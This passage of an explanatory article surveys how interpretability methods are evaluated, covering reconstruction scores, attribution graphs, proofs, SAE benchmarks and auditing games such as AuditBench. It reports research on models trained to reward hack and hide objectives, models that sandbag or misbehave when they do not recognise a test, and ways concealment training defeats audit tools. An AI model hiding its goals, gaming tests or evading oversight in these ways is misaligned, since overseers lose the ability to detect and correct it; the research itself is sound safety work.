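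Lee and colleagues describe three common ways causal claims fail. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one, and several different features may influence the same behaviour. For example, an SAE feature for refusing requests, found using a model's activations on chats, didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text, which a safety team testing only on chats would have missed.

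A successful test can also fail to settle what a feature represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could represent "doctor" or "male", and changing it would have the same effect either way. The difference matters because only the first interpretation suggests that the model infers gender from a profession. The researcher has to test sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't to tell which interpretation is right.

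### A procedure for a sound test

1. Before making the change, write down which output should change, by how much and on which inputs, as well as what should stay the same. State what result would refute the explanation.
2. Find the most plausible rival explanation, and choose a change for which the two predict different results.
3. Take replacement values from real runs where possible, and check that the combined activations resemble ones that occur in normal use.
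4. Repeat the test with another kind of replacement, and report both results along with the inputs that supplied the values.
5. Remove parts together as well as singly, and search for the combination that makes the explanation fail worst.
6. If the test uses a trained map, start with a linear one. Check any map on names or topics absent from its training data, and on a network with random weights.
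7. Repeat the test on the kinds of input the model will meet in use, and report the failures along with the average.

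## Measuring what is left out and what can be guaranteed

An explanation can pass every causal test a researcher thinks of and still describe only part of the network. The most common measure of how much a method captures is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares each activation x with the method's reconstruction x̂ and with the average activation x̄:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

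A method that always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The first layer of the XOR network has the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) on its four inputs, and their average is (1, 0.25). Their squared distances from the average add up to 2.75. Suppose a method reconstructs h₁ exactly but always gives h₂ its average of 0.25. Its squared errors add up to 0.75, so its FVE is 1 − 0.75/2.75 ≈ 0.73.

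Putting these reconstructions back into the network amounts to replacing h₂ with its average, which left only one of the four outputs correct, even though the figure suggests that they capture nearly three quarters of the layer.

Papers also define the measure differently. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) divides by the squared size of the activations without first subtracting their average. In the XOR example, this changes the denominator from 2.75 to 7, so the same reconstruction scores 0.89.

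### Signals too rare or too large for the score

A signal of size s that appears on a fraction p of inputs adds p(1 − p)s² to the variance. Suppose a layer has a total variance of 1,000 and a hidden trigger produces a signal of size 10 on one input in 10,000. The signal adds about 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to the variance. Missing it completely lowers a method's fraction of variance explained (FVE) by about 0.001 percentage points, even if the signal determines what the model does on those inputs.

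Very large signals cause the opposite problem. Language models produce a few enormous activation values, often on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models and found that, because of these values, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, the total unexplained fraction U is

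$$U=w\,U_{\text{direction}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the single direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.89%. The SAEs left 33% of everything else unexplained, but that was only 0.33 × 0.0011, or about 0.04%, of the total, so their FVE was 99.96%.

The same direction distorts the choice of which features to study. An SAE can rebuild it from many different combinations of items, so each training run finds a different one. Removing any item in that combination does a lot of damage, which makes the item seem important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 items that seemed most important had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

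To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top items that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also cut the error on the rest of the activation by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Ordinary SAEs left 12–33% of the rest of the activation unexplained, so most of that error remains. Delisle and Tan trained these fairly small SAEs themselves. In Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of SAEs, the unexplained share outside the direction was about twice the reported share.

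Excluding the extreme tokens can also help, though the score then no longer covers them. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* found that in some layers of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error.

Even a carefully calculated FVE is a poor guide to how useful a reconstruction is. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that learn only the part of an activation that a simple linear formula can't predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when researchers replaced several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the separate effects of features in six SAEs predict their combined effect on behaviour. For three behaviours, unexplained variance was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the predicted effect had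 the wrong sign.

### What is in the unexplained part

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct might consist of features that a larger dictionary would find, or of something that no dictionary of this kind can represent. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate the two by predicting the error as a linear function of the original activation. If an SAE lacks a feature, its error contains that feature's direction, and a linear function can often recover that part of the error.

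The formula typically predicted 70–95% of the variation in the size of the error, but only 15–72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active items stayed the same. Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of it unexplained, while the one trained on the predictable part left 54% unexplained. The items from the unpredictable part were also slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features.

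When Engels and colleagues added the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered about as much of its lost performance as the size of that part would suggest, so it is not just noise that the model ignores. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that newer designs have not improved our understanding of the error, which might even be irreducible.

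Circuits built from SAE items have the same gap. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study that treated the SAE's errors as extra parts of the circuit. Removing these errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 matches the whole model.

### How an attribution graph works

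In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that makes this gap visible for each prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model produces one particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's neuron layers using features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.
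2. Run the model on a prompt and record where each attention head takes its information from. Hold these attention patterns fixed from then on.
3. At every layer and token, calculate the difference between the real output of the neurons and the transcoder's imitation. Add it to the graph as an error node.
4. Calculate how much each input token, active feature and error node contributes directly to each later feature and to the output.
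5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output, then group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the graph predicts.

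The graph reproduces the model's output exactly only because step 3 adds back everything the transcoder got wrong, so the exact match is not evidence that the explanation is correct. Without the corrections, the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, which had 30 million features.

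Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher who traces a path back to one has to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in garbled spelling and random capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably failed on this prompt because it was so strange, and a safety team would especially want to understand prompts like it.

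Step 2 leaves another gap, which no error node marks. When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed a feature marking option B as correct. It didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was the right year, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. They add that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

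### Scoring the graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the words of the prompt without meeting an error node.

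Suppose the words activate feature A, A activates feature B, and B determines the output. If error nodes contribute 10% of the influence on A, on B and on the output, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Errors accumulate at every step, which is one reason to let features skip layers. In one example, the cross-layer graph and a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

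Pruning a graph to make it readable lowers its completeness. In one example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, provide newer figures for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts. They compared four ways of limiting how many features are active:

| How the limit works | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
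|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for active features | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Shared across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Shared across layers for each token | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The first design leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-best replacement score, perhaps because having more active features gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. Even in the design with the best score, more than a third of the influence passes through at least one error node.

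*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts whose next token was easy to predict, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in a dictionary lowers the unexplained variance by only about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, though they tested only a fourfold range of sizes.

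A graph built from the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction errors. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that such a graph has a replacement score of 1 if it includes every neuron, but is then far too large to read. With only 10 to 100 active units allowed, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another didn't.

### From a partial explanation to a guarantee

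None of these scores guarantees that an interpretation matches how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could work differently from the model and fail on unfamiliar inputs. When they made the same change in the model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged more over the following layers.

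A guarantee requires a limit on what the omitted part can do across all relevant inputs. A mathematical proof can provide that limit, while an average such as FVE can't. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the proof approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small networks built like language models, each with a single attention head and no neuron layers, to output the largest of several numbers.

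With four numbers, each taking one of 64 values, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. But ten numbers would give about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and a real language model has vastly more.

A shorter proof uses the mechanism, in which the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A researcher can therefore group the inputs by their largest number and check only the worst case in each group.

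Here is a simplified version with invented values. An attention head turns its scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that, for a particular largest number, the score is always at least 3 higher than the score of any smaller number. With three smaller numbers present, the largest receives a share of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{-3}}=0.87$$

Suppose full attention to the largest number would put the right answer 10 points ahead of any wrong one, while full attention to a smaller number would put it at most 20 points behind. The right answer then leads by at least 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 20 = 6.1. This one calculation proves the network is right on every input in the group.

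If the scores differ by as little as 1, the guaranteed share falls to 0.48 and the lead becomes 0.48 × 10 − 0.52 × 20 = −5.6. The network may still be right on every input in the group, but the proof no longer shows this, so every one has to be counted as a possible error. The researcher can divide the group more finely and check more cases, which makes the proof longer and the guarantee tighter.

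Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. Proofs can therefore also help measure how good an explanation is, since a false or vague account of the network makes it hard to write a short proof with a tight guarantee.

The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. A description such as "the head copies the number it attends to" is only approximately true of the weights, and a proof has to cover the case where all the errors combine in the most harmful way. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.1 points, but each of 64 errors can raise or lower that lead by 0.1. In the worst case they lower it by 6.4, and the proof fails. A larger network would have many more of these errors, at every layer.

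A proof also covers only the property and inputs that someone has defined exactly. A property such as "never helps to build a weapon" is much harder to define than "outputs the largest number".

### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is trying to develop a standard that is less strict than proof but doesn't rely on testing alone. Its heuristic arguments estimate what a network does from its weights, assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a connection between them. The group calls this assumption the presumption of independence.

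In the example above, a heuristic argument would treat each leftover as equally likely to help or harm, independently of the others. Under that assumption, the leftovers would together subtract 3.2 or more on about one input in 26,000. New information can overturn this estimate. If someone discovers that all 64 leftovers depend on the same feature, and so always have the same sign, the estimate rises to one in two. A valid proof can't be overturned this way, but none was available here.

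Such estimates would be most valuable for failures too rare to appear in tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce specific, very unlikely tokens. One approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extended it to the rare cases. The other searched for inputs that made the rare token likely, then corrected the estimate for that biased choice of inputs. Both beat random sampling, and the search did best. This is disappointing for heuristic arguments, because the first approach is closer to them.

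The Alignment Research Center's more recent work shows that even very small networks are hard to understand fully. In January 2026, it published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters and failed.

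### Whether partial evidence is enough

Neel Nanda doesn't expect current research approaches to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. In May 2025 he argued against the common view, which he once held, that interpretability is the most promising way to catch a deceptive AI because an AI can fake its answers more easily than its internal processes.

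His central point is that finding deception is easier than showing its absence. A researcher who finds nothing may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. Even the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata's estimate leaves unexplained could matter. Nanda suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned behaviors. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean part but isn't sure. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is doing to check their tools against, and a capable AI might learn to hide its reasoning from them.

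Nanda thinks testing a model's behaviour has equally deep problems, so he doesn't recommend it as a replacement for interpretability. He also admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He concludes that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, since even an unreliable check helps if it makes different mistakes from the others.

Some evidence suggests that incomplete explanations carry useful signals. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, a classifier given only the structure of attribution graphs could predict which steps in a model's reasoning were wrong. The signs of error differed between kinds of task, so a detector trained on one kind may not work on another.

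How much another check helps depends on whether it misses the same deceptive models as the existing ones. Suppose 10% of the models a company might build are deceptive, a behavioural test misses 20% of those, and no check ever flags an honest model. A model that passes the test then has a 2/92, or 2.2%, chance of being deceptive. Suppose the company adds an interpretability check that misses half of all deceptive models. Passing both lowers the chance to 1.1% if the check's misses are independent of the test's, but leaves it at 2.2% if the check misses every deceptive model that the test misses.

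Five such independent checks after the behavioural test would be needed to bring the chance below 0.1%, and real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a model that recognises a test might behave well and have no deceptive plan active at that moment. The behavioural test and the interpretability tool would then both miss its deception because it recognised the test. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need to try both checks on models they already know to be deceptive.

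## Comparing the method with simpler ones on a real task

The tests so far don't show whether a method is more useful than asking the model, training a probe or reading the training data. To find out, researchers have to compare it with these simpler methods on a task that matters for its own sake.

Researchers need a task that has a known right answer and can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones qualifies, because people can label the requests, but finding readable features does not. Researchers can also train a flaw into a model and ask investigators to find it.

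Researchers should put as much effort into the simple methods as into the new one, with the same labelled examples and as many tuning attempts. Suppose two methods are equally accurate, but chance moves each measured score by about 2 percentage points. A researcher who tries 50 versions of the new method and one of the old, then reports the best of each, will on average find the new method about 4.5 points ahead. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who had hoped SAEs would win, describes promising results that disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong simple method.

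Finally, the test data should differ from the training data in the ways that real use will. A classifier can learn to rely on a coincidental pattern that holds throughout one collection of examples, and testing it on more examples from the same collection won't reveal this.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of this kind, using classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. The researchers added jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They also put some harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count its words. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not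 in the training data.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that uses only a few dictionary items should be less able to learn coincidental patterns than a linear probe, which can use every number in the activation.

Instead, the linear probe generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

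Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded information. Linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data. Testing only on familiar data would have suggested that the reconstructions kept almost everything the task needed.

SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the result slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, other researchers found similar faults by looking at the ordinary texts that a linear probe scored highest.

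Smith and colleagues then gave SAE research lower priority, partly because of negative results elsewhere. They were cautious about explaining their own result. The SAEs may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few concepts. If it isn't, even a perfect dictionary could perform worse than a probe on this task.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and reached a similar conclusion. SAE probes were sometimes better on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simple methods gave no consistent improvement.

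### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) also tested steering, another use of a dictionary, on two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The 500 concepts for each layer came from a published list of SAE labels, so the dictionary had an item that was supposed to represent each concept.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that expressed it, and the researchers added 72 that didn't. The detection test also included difficult cases that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

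$$S=\frac{3}{\frac1{\text{concept}}+\frac1{\text{instruction}}+\frac1{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat the concept's name endlessly.

These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
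| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE item, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item, chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The difference of means is about the simplest way to find a concept's direction. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the SAEs on both tasks, though prompting was far better than either at steering.

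Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. The difference between detection and steering was even clearer with linear probes, which were among the best at detection and among the worst at steering.

Counting words scored 0.914 on the detection task without using the model's activations. The task was so easy that a high score is weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the network. The steering results are more informative because they depend on changing what the model does.

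### Better labels, and concept vectors

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels might be to blame, since they were generated automatically and often described single words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this with human-written labels. They used Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched SAE items to the tags of the posts that activated them, then kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum.

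With these labels, steering with SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several forums. Prompting also improved and remained ahead. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the score for expressing the concept alone, so much of the remaining overall gap came from SAE steering producing answers that were worse in other respects. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which is useful in research but less so in a product.

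The result shows that some SAE items have the effect their labels predict, but not how often a user who needs a particular concept will find an item that works for it, because the procedure kept only the best matches.

A study that appeared in *Science* in February 2026 found a better use for directions inside models. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, started from labelled examples of a concept, as a probe does, instead of training a large dictionary. Their algorithm fits a function f that predicts the strength of the concept from an activation x. It then calculates how sensitive the prediction is to movement in each direction:

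$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest at example i. The algorithm uses M to stretch the data along the directions that most affect the prediction, fits f again, and repeats. The concept vector is the direction to which the final prediction is most sensitive. For example, if f were 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient would be (3, 1) everywhere and the concept vector would point in that direction. The repeated steps matter when the relationship is more complex.

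In a study of hundreds of concepts, Beaglehole and colleagues found that steering could improve a model's abilities more than standard prompting could. They also found that, for monitoring, classifiers built from the model's internal representations detected hallucinations (made-up statements) and toxic content more accurately than models that judged its outputs directly. Neither comparison shows whether concept vectors are better than SAEs.

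The steering result comes from a different task than AxBench's, so the two don't necessarily conflict. AxBench gives a model a higher score for including a named topic in its answer, and developers train models to follow that kind of request. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. Steering results also depend heavily on how researchers find the direction. In AxBench, a single vector trained for steering scored more than five times as high as a linear probe's direction.

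Concept vectors also steered all three model families studied in *From Stories to Features* (2026), which used a score adapted from AxBench to test vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposite features.

### Auditing games

In the tests so far, the researchers specified in advance what each method should look for. A safety team may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. An auditing game imitates this situation. One group trains a flaw into a model, and another investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. The first group can then check the second group's answer.

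In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams of investigators looked for a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to reward hack, meaning that it aimed to score well in training by exploiting faults in how its answers were scored. They had also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective.

The game showed that people can sometimes find a model's hidden objective. But four teams and one model are too few to establish which tools led to success, and a team can't play again once it has learned the answer. In a later game, investigators who could only exchange text with the models couldn't identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

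### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench* so that they could run many more games. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One copy favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Each behaviour appears in four models, for a total of 56. Two of the four learned it from example conversations, and the other two from documents that described the model as having it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to their behaviour, using one of two methods. The stronger method both rewarded evasive answers and penalised confessions.

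The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
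| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the target in an unusual situation, such as writing the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the behaviour may not apply. None of the three reads activations. The helper model writes a varied set of prompts for the tool and runs them all.

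The five tools that read or change activations helped only on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. A company that had tested these tools only on the easier models would have been too confident in them.

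SAEs clearly helped in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that the target expressed only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. SAE items about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about those subjects, and it found the behaviour in 8 runs. But it did so in 15 runs with a simpler tool, fixing the start of the answer with a helper model, and in 14 with Activation Oracles.

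### Why useful evidence did not always help

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

First, the investigator often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue raw text, it never did so. When it could write the start of the target's answer, it often used words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper models improved results largely because they did this work for it.

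Misleading evidence also left the investigator less time for better questions. Steering towards honesty often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then spent time looking for those faults. Petri's transcripts caused a similar problem, because the investigator relied on them and asked the target only about a third as many questions of its own.

The investigator also had trouble turning correct evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE found items for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the behaviour. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for this kind of cheating.

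So the success rates depend on both the tool and the investigator. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same SAE items, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that helper models may matter less as agents improve. The comparison also favoured the tools with helpers because the investigator could give the helper a hint about what to try, whereas the SAE and Activation Oracle tools used activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts activated the hidden behaviour, there may have been little for those tools to find.

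The planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The researchers created each flaw with a short, narrow round of training, which tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually over ordinary training could be more spread out.

### Should such tasks decide what researchers work on?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a version they can test on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. They develop more complicated methods only if the simple ones fail.

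One of their reasons is their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but nobody could say what a smaller error would allow people to do. They learned more from the tests on real tasks. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. If researchers already know what they want to study, the post recommends collecting examples of it instead.

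The post's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers computed a vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector. Nanda and his colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether such a change stops the model from recognising the test or causes the misbehaviour as a side effect.

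Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing one value at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the programmer can easily misunderstand the program. A debugger shows what the program is doing at each step, so several wrong assumptions may become obvious at once.

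Gao's other main argument is about future models, which may differ greatly from today's. A safety method that works now may fail on them, and someone who knows why it works has a better chance of predicting that failure than someone who knows only that it has worked so far.

He also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. Every current method scores zero on the strictest ablation and simulation tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The 2022 circuit for sentences about Mary and John contained 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI trained those models to have simple circuits, and Gao only expects that the approach will extend to existing models.

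One reply to Gao's post argues that no person could fully understand a model, because it contains too much detail about the world. Even a perfect answer to one narrow question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter sees little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic aims if ambitious researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable.

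According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the work that survives under the pragmatic view will be whatever beats the simple methods, whether or not it produces understanding. AxBench shows that this can happen, since counting words did well at detection but revealed nothing about Gemma. The choice of task can reduce the problem. Nanda and his colleagues also count auditing games and predicting a model's behaviour as suitable tasks, and it is harder to do well on those without learning something about the model.

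A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, gives more recent examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In one of them, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, helped other researchers design better language models of a different type. Such cases show that understanding can be useful in unexpected ways, but not that it has to be complete, since nobody fully understood the models in question.

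The pragmatic view would gain support if tools chosen using today's tasks kept working on new models and new kinds of flaw. AuditBench gives reason to doubt that they will, because tools that helped with one kind of training often didn't help with another. The view would also gain support if detailed circuit explanations continued to add nothing to what probes and well-designed prompts can find.

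The best evidence for the ambitious view would be an explanation that predicts which models a simple tool will fail on before anyone runs the test. It would also help if, in an auditing game, a team using circuits found flaws that equally well-resourced teams missed. Gao expects that fully understanding a model as small as GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2. If so, explaining each model should make the next larger one easier to explain. If researchers have to start again each time, they are unlikely to reach the largest models this way.

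## A full assessment worked through: natural language autoencoders

Most of the methods so far give the user numbers, labels or diagrams to interpret. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, produce ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models, one of which turns an activation into a few short passages of text while the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Anthropic used NLAs to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. We assess NLAs against the eight requirements here because their output is easy to read and therefore easy to believe.

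### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target, the model under study. The first half, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt containing one placeholder token and an instruction to write a description. The activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, so the verbalizer processes it as if it were a word. The second half, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It takes the description as input, and a simple learned formula converts its final activation into the reconstruction.

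If h is the activation, z is the description the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between h and R(z):

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1.

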